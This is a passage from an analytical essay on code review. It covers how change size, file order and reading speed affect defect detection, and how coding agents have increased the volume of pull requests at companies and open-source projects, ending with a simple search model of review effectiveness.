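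*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) looked at review comments at Microsoft instead. The share of comments that were useful to the author fell as a change included more files, with a noticeable decline from about 20 files. This is some evidence that feedback gets worse on changes that touch many files. But many useful comments have nothing to do with defects, and a reviewer could make a smaller share of useful comments while still catching every serious bug. A limit of 20 files also can't be converted into a number of lines.

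*Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined whether pull requests had latent bugs, which are bugs found after review. More than 60% of pull requests with two or three files had them, compared with 35.1% of those with ten files and over 59% of those with more than 20. The relationship was statistically significant but weak (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.095). The high rate among the smallest changes is odd, because larger changes contain more code and so should have more bugs. It suggests that changes of different sizes also differ in other ways, such as the kind of work they involve. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that fewer files are always safer, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers did.

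Practitioners disagree about how large a change should be. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that most open-source projects have no fixed upper limit. It quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, and a developer in another survey who felt unable to review more than 50 lines well. These opinions show what sizes people will tolerate, but an engineer who accepts a large change may still miss a lot in it and usually won't find out.

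### Two thirds of defects in one size band

A more recent statistic from a much larger dataset seems to support the limit. *Modern Code Review* states that 66% to 75% of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, based on 212,687 pull requests in 82 open-source projects. It credits the figure to *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025).

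According to the paper's abstract, the researchers used a language model to score the quality of those 212,687 pull requests against six software engineering competencies. They also compared six language models at rewriting pull-request descriptions, and had 38 software professionals rate descriptions written by people and by models. The textbook's attribution is doubtful because the abstract doesn't report defects by change size, and a quality score isn't a count of the defects that reviewers found.

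Even if the percentage is correct, it doesn't measure how well people review changes of that size. The share of all found defects that falls in one size band is

(changes in the band × average defects present × effectiveness) ÷ all defects found.

A band can have a large share because it contains many changes or many defects, even if reviewers miss a lot of them. Here is an invented project:

| Lines in the change | Changes | Defects present | Defects found | Effectiveness | Share of all defects found |
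|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 18% |
| 200 to 400 | 100 | 600 | 300 | 50% | 68% |
| Over 400 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 14% |

Changes of 200 to 400 lines account for 68% of the defects found, but reviewers are worst at catching defects in changes of this size. They have a 50% chance of catching a defect in one, compared with 80% in a smaller change.

The share also depends on how authors divide their work. If this team split every 300-line change into three changes of 100 lines, the middle band's share would shrink even if reviewers caught the same defects.

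## The same defect in a small and a large change

Baum and colleagues' 2019 experiment avoids the main weakness of the Cisco study because the researchers knew how many defects each change contained. They also put the same mistake, a pair of swapped arguments, in both a small change and a large one.

### How the experiment worked

Fifty people completed the experiment, including 46 professional developers. Fifteen of the 50 worked at one software company and took part one at a time in a quiet room. The other 35 took part online. All the code came from the text editor jEdit, which none of the participants had contributed to.

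Each participant first reviewed the small change that lets users rearrange columns, then answered a few questions about what the code did. They then reviewed two large changes in random order. Participants could take as long as they liked, and they didn't know how many reviews to expect. The researchers raffled three prizes of €200 among participants with above-median efficiency, which gave people some reason to work quickly.

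One of the large changes was a refactoring, a reorganisation of code that is not meant to alter what the program does. It moved the editor's file operations to a newer system for running tasks in the background. The other added a search feature that lets users look for whole words and text patterns at the same time. Both touched seven files, a number the researchers chose because it is close to the median for commercial code reviews. The changes are therefore "large" only compared with the 31-line one.

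| Change | Lines shown | Defects present | Mean defects found | Effectiveness | Mean time (minutes) | Review rate (lines per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 31 | 3 | 1.76 | 59% | 8.5 | 220 |
| Search feature | 233 | 10 | 3.50 | 35% | 26.9 | 520 |
| Refactoring | 490 | 9 | 3.16 | 35% | 23.9 | 1,230 |

The review rates come from the mean times, so they are only approximate.

Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. They also found more defects per hour in the small change, 15.65 compared with 9.47. But the hourly figures are hard to interpret because the small change had about 97 defects per thousand lines, while the search feature had 43 and the refactoring 18. A reviewer who read every change equally well and at the same speed would still find more defects per hour in the small one.

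The overall percentages are hard to compare too, because the small change had no defect as difficult as the possible stall in concurrent code. The swapped arguments allow a fairer comparison.

### Why swapped arguments are hard to spot

The small change includes a function that takes two numbers, a column's old position and its new position, in that order. The line that calls the function passes the new position first. If the user drags column 2 to position 5, the program instead moves the data for column 5 to position 2.

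The function looks correct because it moves data from the first position to the second. The call also looks correct because it passes two sensible values. The code still compiles because both values are whole numbers. To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to remember the order of the arguments in one place while reading the other.

Baum and colleagues call a defect delocalized if a reviewer can find it only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood had used the term for many of the defects that were hard to find in an inspection experiment. They argued that object-oriented programming, which divides a program into many interacting units, made the problem more common.

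### What happened to the swapped arguments

In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found the swap. The refactoring contained two more swaps, and reviewers found each of them at most slightly more than half as often.

| When people reviewed the refactoring | Found the swap in the small change | Found the refactoring's swap 1 | Found the refactoring's swap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search feature (25 people) | 76% | 36% | 32% |
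| After the search feature (25 people) | 76% | 40% | 32% |

All four differences between the small change and the refactoring were statistically significant. The test compares each reviewer with themselves, so differences in ability between reviewers can't explain the result. Among the 25 people who reviewed the refactoring before the search feature, ten found the swap in the small change but missed swap 1 in the refactoring, and nobody did the reverse.

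The small change always came first, so people might have done worse on the refactoring because they were tired. However, they found the swaps about equally often whether the refactoring was their second review or their third. Practice should also have helped with the refactoring, because anyone who had just noticed one pair of swapped arguments had a reason to look for others. Tiredness therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

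The swaps were in different pieces of code, and some may have been easier to see for reasons unrelated to the size of the change. With only one swap in the small change and two in the refactoring, the exact drop doesn't mean much. But the comparison is still much better evidence of a size effect than the Cisco chart.

Size may matter less for defects that a reviewer can find in one place. With the delocalized defects subtracted from the reported totals, reviewers found 50% of the other defects in the small change, 41% in the search feature and 35% in the refactoring, a smaller drop than for the swaps. But these were different mistakes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

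### Reviewers also read the large changes faster

Reviewers read the small change at about 220 lines an hour, close to the recommended 200. They read the search feature more than twice as fast and the refactoring more than five times as fast. At the pace of the small change, the refactoring would have taken about two and a quarter hours, but they spent an average of 24 minutes on it.

The true difference in reading speed was probably smaller, because reading the description and writing comments also take time, and they take up a larger part of a short review. If they took three of the 8.5 minutes spent on the small change, people read its code at about 340 lines an hour. That is still well below the uncorrected rate for either large change.

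Reviewers in the experiment chose how long to spend, as most people do at work, and they missed more of the defects in large changes. The experiment doesn't show whether, if they had spent two hours on the refactoring, they would have done as well on it as on the small change.

Baum and colleagues suggest that the large changes may have overloaded reviewers, or that reviewers may have read faster or been less motivated. If overload were the cause, people with less working memory should have lost more effectiveness on the large changes. The researchers found no such pattern that came close to statistical significance, but only 45 people took the memory test, so they could easily have missed a real difference. The results don't show whether reviewers were unable to cope with the large changes or didn't try hard enough.

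Time spent reviewing was the best predictor of the total number of defects a person found. In the researchers' regression model, each extra 15 minutes across the three reviews went with about one more defect found, out of 22. Time alone accounted for about 28% of the variation between people, and no other factor improved the model enough to be included. As with the Nuremberg reviews, some of this relationship may arise because finding more defects makes a review longer. More conscientious people may also take longer and read more carefully.

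### Twice the lines, the same effectiveness

The refactoring was more than twice as long as the search feature, yet reviewers found 35% of the defects in each and spent slightly less time on the refactoring. Line count is an incomplete measure of how hard a change is to review.

The likely reason is that much of the refactoring was moved code. A reviewer who recognises a moved block can check that it is unchanged without working out its logic again. The search feature had fewer lines but more complicated logic. Its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, was 83, compared with 57 for the refactoring and 12 for the small change.

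Baum and colleagues wonder whether they happened to pick two equally difficult changes, or whether effectiveness stops falling once a change reaches a certain size, but two changes are too few to tell. The small change was both shorter and simpler than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and complexity.

A change can get a poor review even when it falls within the usual limit of 200 to 400 lines. Reviewers missed nearly two thirds of the defects in the search feature, which was 233 lines long.

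### How far the results apply to ordinary reviews

The percentages themselves probably don't carry over to everyday work. Reviewers usually know the program, and someone who had used the column function before might spot swapped arguments immediately. Reviewers can also ask the author questions, which the participants couldn't do.

However, the participants never needed to look beyond the code on their screens. In ordinary reviews, the function might be in a file that the change doesn't touch, so the reviewer would see only the faulty call. Reviewers sometimes draw on code elsewhere in the program. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on pull requests by coding agents and found that 6.5% named something that already existed outside the change. In one example, a reviewer recommended a function defined in an untouched file. The true share is probably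 higher because the method misses many such references. However, many of these comments have nothing to do with defects.

The code also had far more defects than usual, and one participant said they rarely saw code that bad. People who keep finding mistakes have good reason to keep looking, but a reviewer at work may read several changes without finding anything serious and could become less alert.

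Of the 92 people who submitted a review of the small change, 24 dropped out during their first large review and another 13 during their second. On average, those who dropped out had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change. The results therefore describe relatively capable and persistent reviewers, and Baum and colleagues expect stronger effects in a more representative group.

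### How much working memory matters

Working memory is the short-term store people use while processing information, for example to remember the order of a function's arguments while looking for the call. The researchers tested it by showing participants letters one at a time, with arithmetic problems in between, and asking them to recall the letters in order. The average score was about 42 out of 50.

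People with higher memory scores tended to find more delocalized defects (Kendall's tau = 0.24). If there were no ties, this would mean that in 62% of pairs of participants, the person with the better memory also found more of these defects. For all other defects, the correlation was almost zero (−0.01). This fits the idea that a reviewer has to hold one part of the code in mind to recognise a delocalized defect in another.

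People who found many delocalized defects generally had high memory scores, but many people with high scores found few. In the researchers' model, scoring ten points higher on the memory test was associated with finding about as many more delocalized defects as reviewing for 40 more minutes. Reviewers have more control over how long they spend on a review than over their memory. Regular reviewing practice was also associated with finding more of these defects in the model.

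AI reviewers also have trouble with defects spread across files. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that eight AI agents found 69.6% of security flaws whose cause lay in one file, but only 38.5% of those involving five or more. The size of the change doesn't fully explain the gap, because among changes to six or more files the figures were still 59.0% and 38.6%. Flaws that involve many files may also be subtler in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the limits of human memory are only part of why these defects are hard to find.

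### Does the order of the parts matter?

If reviewers struggle to connect distant parts of a change, putting related parts next to each other might help. Baum and colleagues tested this with the two large changes. They split each change into parts, mostly whole functions, and identified related parts, such as a function and one it called. They arranged the parts in orders that their theory predicted would be better or worse for the reviewer. Some orders kept each file together, and others mixed parts from different files.

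| Comparison | People | Median defects per hour, better order | Median defects per hour, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst orders, files kept together | 18 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Best and worst orders, files mixed | 18 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Worst order with files together, and worst with files mixed | 14 | 11.9 | 12.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The orders that kept files together gave the most promising result. With the files mixed, the better order had a higher median but a slightly lower mean (9.4 against 9.8). The researchers had planned for at least 60 participants, and after the dropouts they had to analyse three small groups separately. The experiment was inconclusive about whether the better order helps.

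There is better evidence that the position of a file matters. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, gave 106 people a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. One file had a condition that missed a case described in the documentation, and another lacked a "break" statement, which let the program run on into the wrong branch. The researchers randomly chose which of these two files each person saw at the top and which at the bottom.

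When the file with the missing case came first, 61% of people found the defect, compared with 36% when it came last. The paper reports this difference as 64% lower odds of finding the defect, which is not the same as 64% fewer people finding it. For the missing "break", the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also had the first file on screen for longer than the last, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1.

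This experiment may explain some of the size effect. The code and the defect were the same in both arrangements, and the researchers had avoided links between the two faulty files. A reviewer could find the missing case without remembering anything from the other end of the change, but often missed it when it came last. Larger changes have more files near the bottom of the list, where reviewers may pay less attention.

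Most participants didn't think position had affected them. Developers seem more worried when asked about file order in general. In a survey of 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 63.9% were concerned or unsure whether the default order might make them overlook bugs, and only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal.

In real projects, the link between position and later bugs is much weaker. *Does Order Matter?* reports that 56.7% of files in first position had latent bugs, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The correlation was only 0.022. Even this difference may not be an effect of position, because only a large change can have a thirtieth file. The measure of bugs is also crude, since it counts a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it includes a bug fix to that file.

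The same study found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Compounded over ten extra files, the reduction is about 60%. Reviewers may be spreading their attention more thinly, but larger changes may also include more routine files that need no comment.

Reviewers don't always follow the order on the screen, which could also weaken the effect of position in practice. Bouraffa and Zaidman (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, found that reviewers commented out of alphabetical order in 44.6% of 23,241 pull requests. In about a fifth of those, they commented on files in order of change size, largest first. A reviewer who does this may give full attention to a risky file at the bottom of the list and leave the small edits until last.

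## How coding agents alter the size and number of changes

Coding agents could increase the size of changes, their number, or both. Larger changes are harder to review well, as Baum and colleagues' experiment suggests, and more changes leave reviewers less time for each one. Companies' internal records and public GitHub data differ on how agents affect size, but both kinds of increase have occurred at some companies.

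### Three times as many lines at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that "significant lines of code" per human-landed change ("landed" is Meta's word for merged) rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes over 80% of that increase to agents.

If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines a month (2.059 × 1.51). Reviewers would need about three times as many hours to read them all at their old speed. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

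Many of the agents' changes are routine. Meta's RACER agent, for example, does chores such as deleting unused code and fixing broken tests. At the time of the study, it was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

The growth in size may partly reflect which changes still reach people. Meta's automated review system now lands many low-risk changes without a human reviewer. If these are smaller than average, excluding them raises the average size of human-landed changes, even if nobody writes larger ones. Reviewers would still see larger changes on average, but agents wouldn't be the whole cause.

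### More pull requests at hundreds of companies

Meta's figures compare the company with itself a year earlier, so they also reflect the effects of everything else that changed there that year. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tried to isolate the effect of AI tools by comparing companies that adopted them at different times. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work.

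Suppose one firm starts using agents in March and another in September. Until September, the second firm's output indicates roughly how the first firm's output would have changed without agents. The researchers subtract the second firm's change in output from the first's, and combine many such comparisons. This works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because much of the difference in timing comes from how long firms spend on security checks, legal approval and trials. The estimates cover everyone at a firm, including engineers who hardly use the tools, so the effect on a heavy user is probably larger.

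The economists published two sets of estimates in 2026. The August version covers 718 firms through March 2026, and the November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms through August. The table shows the estimated changes after a firm adopted agents. The August review figures come from an AI-written summary, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). All the November figures, including the sample size, come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

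| Outcome | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | Small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

At these firms, agents mostly increased the number of changes. Lines of code rose only slightly more than pull requests, which works out to about 6% more lines per pull request in both versions (1.30 ÷ 1.23 and 1.44 ÷ 1.357). This rough estimate is consistent with Pipeline Mag's report that the August version found no significant change in pull-request size.

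Finished work grew less than code did. The August version counted completed tasks and projects in Jira, a work-tracking program, and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The November estimate for tasks is slightly above that limit, so the earlier conclusion that agents produced no measurable increase in finished work now looks too strong. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that gains in code writing had only partly reached released software, and attributed the gap to human bottlenecks.

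Review time includes all the time before approval, and much of it is waiting. Woodruff reports that pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and that active review then took 58.5% longer. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, so a firm can't quickly add capacity by assigning reviewers from elsewhere.

Woodruff reports an estimated 43.4% increase in review labour, almost the same as the 44% increase in lines of code. If labour here means hours, reviewers read at nearly the same average rate as before. The typical Jellyfish customer would then be quite different from the hurried reviewers at Lucent in Nuremberg, although an average could hide a lot of skimming at some firms.

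In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes also rose, by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%, according to Pipeline Mag. Agents may have submitted worse drafts, but some firms may also have raised their standards. One junior engineer told the researchers that their company had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. Reviewers also request changes for reasons other than defects, so the increase doesn't show that they became better at finding defects.

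Woodruff notes that bug reports per developer also did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, given how much more code these firms wrote. But bug reports count only problems that people noticed and recorded, and some of the new code may not have been in use long enough for its defects to show.

### Larger changes where people used AI heavily

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the added pull requests were larger, even though such a target gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces.

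A study of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 used a company's own records of when its 802 developers used AI tools. It compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use didn't change to account for wider trends. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with continued use. The company came close to its target in April 2026. The added pull requests included proportionally more features and bug fixes and fewer routine changes. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

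This result may differ from Chen and Stratton's flat pull-request size because people at this company used the tools more heavily. The company put no budget limit on AI, and by the end of the study it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The average Jellyfish customer probably used agents much less. He et al. regard the company as closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

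Pull requests have also grown larger among customers of DX, another company that measures developer productivity. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that their median pull request grew by 64%. A few very large changes can't explain an increase in the median. But DX's customers may differ from other companies, and the figure alone doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI.

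### Public pull requests by agents are often smaller

Open-source data seem to contradict the idea that agents write larger changes. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, using the AIDev dataset that Li and colleagues compiled. They found that human pull requests generally changed more lines, touched more files and often had more commits. (A commit is a saved step in the work, and a pull request can contain many.)

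They measured the differences with Cliff's delta. For a randomly chosen pull request from each group, this is

delta = P(human one is larger) − P(agent one is larger).

A delta of 0 means neither group's pull requests tend to be larger, and a delta of 1 means the human pull request is always larger. The last column below converts each delta into the chance that the human pull request is larger, assuming no ties.

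| Measure | Cliff's delta | Human one larger |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.54 | 77% |
| Files touched | 0.45 | 72% |
| Lines deleted | 0.45 | 72% |
| Lines added | 0.28 | 64% |
| Lines added and deleted | 0.32 | 66% |

By the usual convention, the difference in lines changed is small and the difference in commits is large. The number of files matters more to a reviewer than the number of commits, because the reviewer usually sees the commits' combined result.

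The agents' pull requests had 440,295 commits in total, or about 18 each, while the human ones had 23,242, or about 5 each. Yet the paper describes typical agent pull requests as having fewer commits than human ones. A minority of agent pull requests with hundreds of commits could explain this discrepancy, but the paper may also have reversed the comparison.

The line counts also overstate how much reviewers had to read, especially for pull requests with many commits, because Ogenrwot and Businge added up the lines changed in every commit. A line rewritten in three commits counts three times, although the reviewer sees only the final version.

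A second study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from popular Python projects. Most of the differences were small in practical terms.

### Why company records and public samples disagree

Meta compared this year's changes with last year's, while the GitHub studies compared agents' changes with people's over roughly the same period. Changes from both agents and people could grow over time without a difference between the groups.

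The human group also contains some agent-written code, because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues recognised agents' work by signs such as a branch name starting with "codex/" or a note crediting Claude as co-author. Agent-written code that a developer submitted without any such sign was counted as human. Company records of tool use can capture some of this work.

OpenAI's Codex submitted 6,057 of the 9,428 agent pull requests in the Python data. Maintainers merged 90% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 38% for another agent, Devin. After the researchers excluded rejected pull requests, Codex accounted for about three quarters of the rest. Ogenrwot and Businge found that Codex and Claude Code varied more in the size of their changes than Copilot, Cursor and Devin did, so a different mix of agents could give a different result.

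The tasks also differed between the studies. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mainly used agents for repetitive, well-structured work, whereas the extra pull requests in He and colleagues' study tended to be features and bug fixes. An agent asked to update a setting will make a smaller change than the same agent asked to build a new dashboard.

The public samples are also older. The AIDev dataset ends in August 2025 and the Python study in November 2025. At He and colleagues' company, the share of AI-authored pull requests rose most steeply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. The open-source studies therefore mostly cover agents and habits from before this rise.

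Finally, average change size can grow even if the typical pull request stays the same. Suppose a team submits nine changes of 50 lines and one of 550, which gives a mean of 100 lines and a median of 50. If the largest change grows to 1,610 lines and the others stay the same, the mean rises by 106%, about as much as at Meta, while the median is still 50. In that case, reviewers would need help only with the one huge change.

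The company records are probably the better guide for a company that uses agents heavily today, because they cover more recent work and include code that agents wrote under a person's name. They show a large increase in the number of changes more consistently than an increase in the size of each change.

### Too many pull requests at Apache DataFusion

The number of changes alone can overwhelm reviewers, as the maintainers of Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, found in 2026. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

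One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Others submitted work to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had opened over 500 pull requests. Lamb infers that most of the new submissions came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no checking by a person.

A backlog can grow this way even if reviewers fall only slightly behind each day. If the increase from 300 to 500 took two months, the project received about three more pull requests a day than the maintainers closed.

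Small changes still take time because the reviewer has to decide whether the project wants them. Lamb often sees AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. In one case, different authors submitted a series of patches that changed how DataFusion plans subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch added a special case and introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began work on a general design. Reviewing each patch more carefully might have caught some of the bugs, but somebody still had to notice that the whole approach was wrong.

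The maintainers responded mainly by limiting what reached them. Contributors without write access can now have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts, so they must choose the ones that matter most. The project also tells agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers now more quickly close those that lack it. They use a script to identify unusually prolific authors, and close pull requests when the author ignores review comments or replies with unedited agent output.

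Automated tests had become a second bottleneck, with some jobs waiting more than seven hours to start. The project now runs these tests in contributors' own copies of the code, using their computing allowance, and the wait for its own tests has fallen to minutes.

Despite these measures, Lamb reports that the number of open pull requests was still climbing in December. Because the cap limits the number of pull requests but not their size, it could also encourage contributors to combine several small changes into one large one, although Lamb doesn't report this happening.

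### Large changes that reviewers cut down

A single change can also be too large. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes spending days on a feature for an AI agent, including a rewritten dashboard, and submitting it all as one enormous pull request. Boonstra's team found that its bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

In one of the two cases for which Lamb gives line counts, a pull request added 1,526 lines, including long comments that obscured what the code did. Lamb asked the author to read the comments and explain them in their own words. After a few rounds, the pull request added 1,164 lines, about 24% fewer.

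The other began with more than 1,200 lines of changes to code and tests, and Lamb found it hard to verify how the program's behaviour would change. The maintainers merged a 191-line version that made the new behaviour easy to see. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and splitting the original into six smaller changes would not have removed the extra lines. But Lamb had to deal with the long version first, so shortening it mainly saved time for people who read the code later.

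## What the older findings predict for agent-sized changes

At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes five to ten hours to review. A reviewer who spends half an hour on it reads 4,000 lines an hour, more than three times as fast as participants read the refactoring in the experiment by Baum and colleagues.

The number of changes matters too. Suppose a company's developers start submitting three times as many lines, roughly the growth that the figures from Adams and colleagues imply for Meta. The company could triple its reviewing hours, but a reviewer who spent five hours a week would then spend 15. If the hours stay the same, reviewers can keep their old pace and let the queue grow, or read three times as fast and probably find a smaller share of the defects. The examples below use invented teams to show how large these effects could be.

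### Keeping the old pace

Suppose a team spends 40 hours a week on review at 250 lines an hour, so it reviews 10,000 lines a week. Its developers used to write the same amount. Now they submit 30,000 lines a week, and the reviewers still take the oldest changes first.

| End of week | Lines submitted so far | Lines reviewed so far | Lines waiting | Wait for a new change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 weeks |
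| 2 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 120,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 8 weeks |
| 8 | 240,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 16 weeks |

The reviewers can still find the same share of defects in what they read. But a change submitted after a month waits eight weeks for review, and by then other people may have edited the same files.

A much smaller overload also makes the queue grow, but more slowly. With 11,000 lines arriving each week, the queue would reach 26,000 lines after half a year, a wait of more than two and a half weeks. It keeps growing until developers submit less, the team finds more time for reviewing, or reviewers speed up. Few teams would accept a 16-week wait, so reviewers probably feel pressure to read faster as the queue grows.

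### Reading three times as fast

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study by Russell in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. That works out to about 5.6, 6.8 and 6.0 errors an hour, close to the rate of the hypothetical reviewer who finds six defects an hour at any speed. If the code was equally faulty in each case, tripling the pace from 150 to 450 lines an hour cut the share of errors they found by about 60%.

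The same source cites data from Basili and Perricone that fit this pattern less well. Their inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour and 1.2% at 150, so tripling the pace reduced detection by only a quarter. At 200 lines an hour, they found errors in only 0.6% of lines. That detection halved when the pace rose by a third suggests that the code also differed.

### A simple search model

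A formula from the theory of searching at sea gives a rough way to predict effectiveness from reading time:

share found = 1 − exp(−k × time ÷ lines).

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and k is the number of lines the reviewer effectively checks per minute.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives the original version for a searcher who follows a path of length L through an area A and spots anything within a strip of width W. Cut the path into n short pieces placed at random. Each piece has a chance of WL ÷ nA of passing over the target, so the chance that all of them miss is

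(1 − WL ÷ nA)^n,

which approaches exp(−WL ÷ A) as n grows. For code review, the lines take the place of the area, and k × time takes the place of the area swept.

If the reviewer effectively checks as many lines as the change contains, the model predicts that they find 63% of the defects. They miss the rest because they check some parts twice and others not at all. The U.S. Coast Guard treats random search as a lower bound for an organised search, so a reviewer who works through the code systematically might do better.

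In this model, only the time spent per line matters, and the size of a change has no effect of its own. That makes it a useful baseline for Baum and colleagues' results. Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change after an average of 8.49 minutes on 31 lines, which gives

k = −ln(1 − 0.59) × 31 ÷ 8.49 ≈ 3.3 lines per minute.

The table applies the same k to the two large changes.

| Change | Lines | Mean time (minutes) | Share predicted | Share found |
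|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 31 | 8.49 | 59% (used to set k) | 59% |
| Search feature | 233 | 26.88 | 31% | 35% |
| Refactoring | 490 | 23.85 | 15% | 35% |

The prediction for the search feature is close, but this may be partly luck. If people spent three minutes of each review on the description and their comments, k calculated from the remaining time is about 5.0, and the prediction becomes 40%. The changes also contained different defects.

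The prediction for the refactoring is far too low under either assumption, probably because the moved code was quicker to check than its length suggests. With a k of 3.3, reviewers did as well as the model would predict for a change of about 180 lines. This explanation is only after the fact, since one could choose an effective length to fit any result. Still, it suggests that a formula based on line counts underestimates how well reviewers do on repetitive changes.

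With those reservations, here is what the model predicts for reviewers with a k of 3.3:

| Review rate (lines per hour) | Time for 2,000 lines | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 hours | 63% |
| 400 | 5 hours | 39% |
| 600 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 28% |
| 1,200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 15% |
| 4,000 | 30 minutes | 5% |

Suppose a team reads at 200 lines an hour, and its code contains 100 defects a month. The reviewers find 63 and miss 37. If the amount of code triples and they read at 600 lines an hour, they find 28% of 300 defects. That is 84, more than before, but they miss 216, almost six times as many as before.

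The formula also implies that a reviewer with enough time would find everything, which is unrealistic. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) describes military experiments in which soldiers often failed to find a target even with unlimited time. The researchers therefore multiply the exponential formula by a ceiling, which differs between observers and falls as the scene becomes more cluttered. Code review probably has a ceiling too. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a customer needs a certain feature won't notice its removal by reading more slowly.

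### What the model implies for dividing a change

Suppose a reviewer has five hours for a 2,000-line change. If the author splits it into ten 200-line changes and the reviewer spends half an hour on each, the review time is 0.15 minutes per line either way. The model therefore predicts that the reviewer finds 39% of the defects in both cases. Splitting a change doesn't help the reviewer find more defects if the total time and k stay the same.

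Splitting the change could even reduce the share of defects found. If the reviewer needs ten minutes to get oriented in each change, 290 minutes remain for reading the unsplit version and 200 for reading the ten pieces. The predicted share then falls from 38% to 28%.

Splitting a change can help if it leads people to spend more time per line. Baum and colleagues' participants read the small change much more slowly than the large ones. In the model, if our reviewer spent ten hours instead of five because the pieces were smaller, the share of defects found would rise from 39% to 63%. Ten hours on the unsplit change would do just as well, but the reviewer may be less willing to spend that long on it.

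The other possibility is that reviewers find more defects per minute in smaller changes. Related code may be easier to compare in a small change, and attention may be more even. Suppose the reviewer spends all five hours on the first half of the 2,000 lines and skips the rest. They find 63% of the defects in that half, or about 31% overall if defects are spread evenly, compared with 39% if they divide their time equally. Fregnan and colleagues found that people kept the first file on screen longer than the last, so more even attention may be an advantage of smaller changes. Dividing time equally is wasteful, though, if most of the defects are in one file and the reviewer knows which.

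The swapped arguments in Baum and colleagues' experiment give a rough check on whether a minute of review is more effective in a small change. Reviewers found 76% of the swaps in the small change, which implies a k of 5.2 for this kind of defect. With that k, the model predicts they would find 22% of the swaps in the refactoring. They found 38% of one and 32% of the other, so shorter reading time per line is more than enough to explain the drop. But if the refactoring was only as hard to read as 180 lines, the model predicts 50%, which is more than they found. The check is therefore inconclusive, and experiments that divide a change and record the reviewer's time would be a better test.

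### Why agent-written changes may be different

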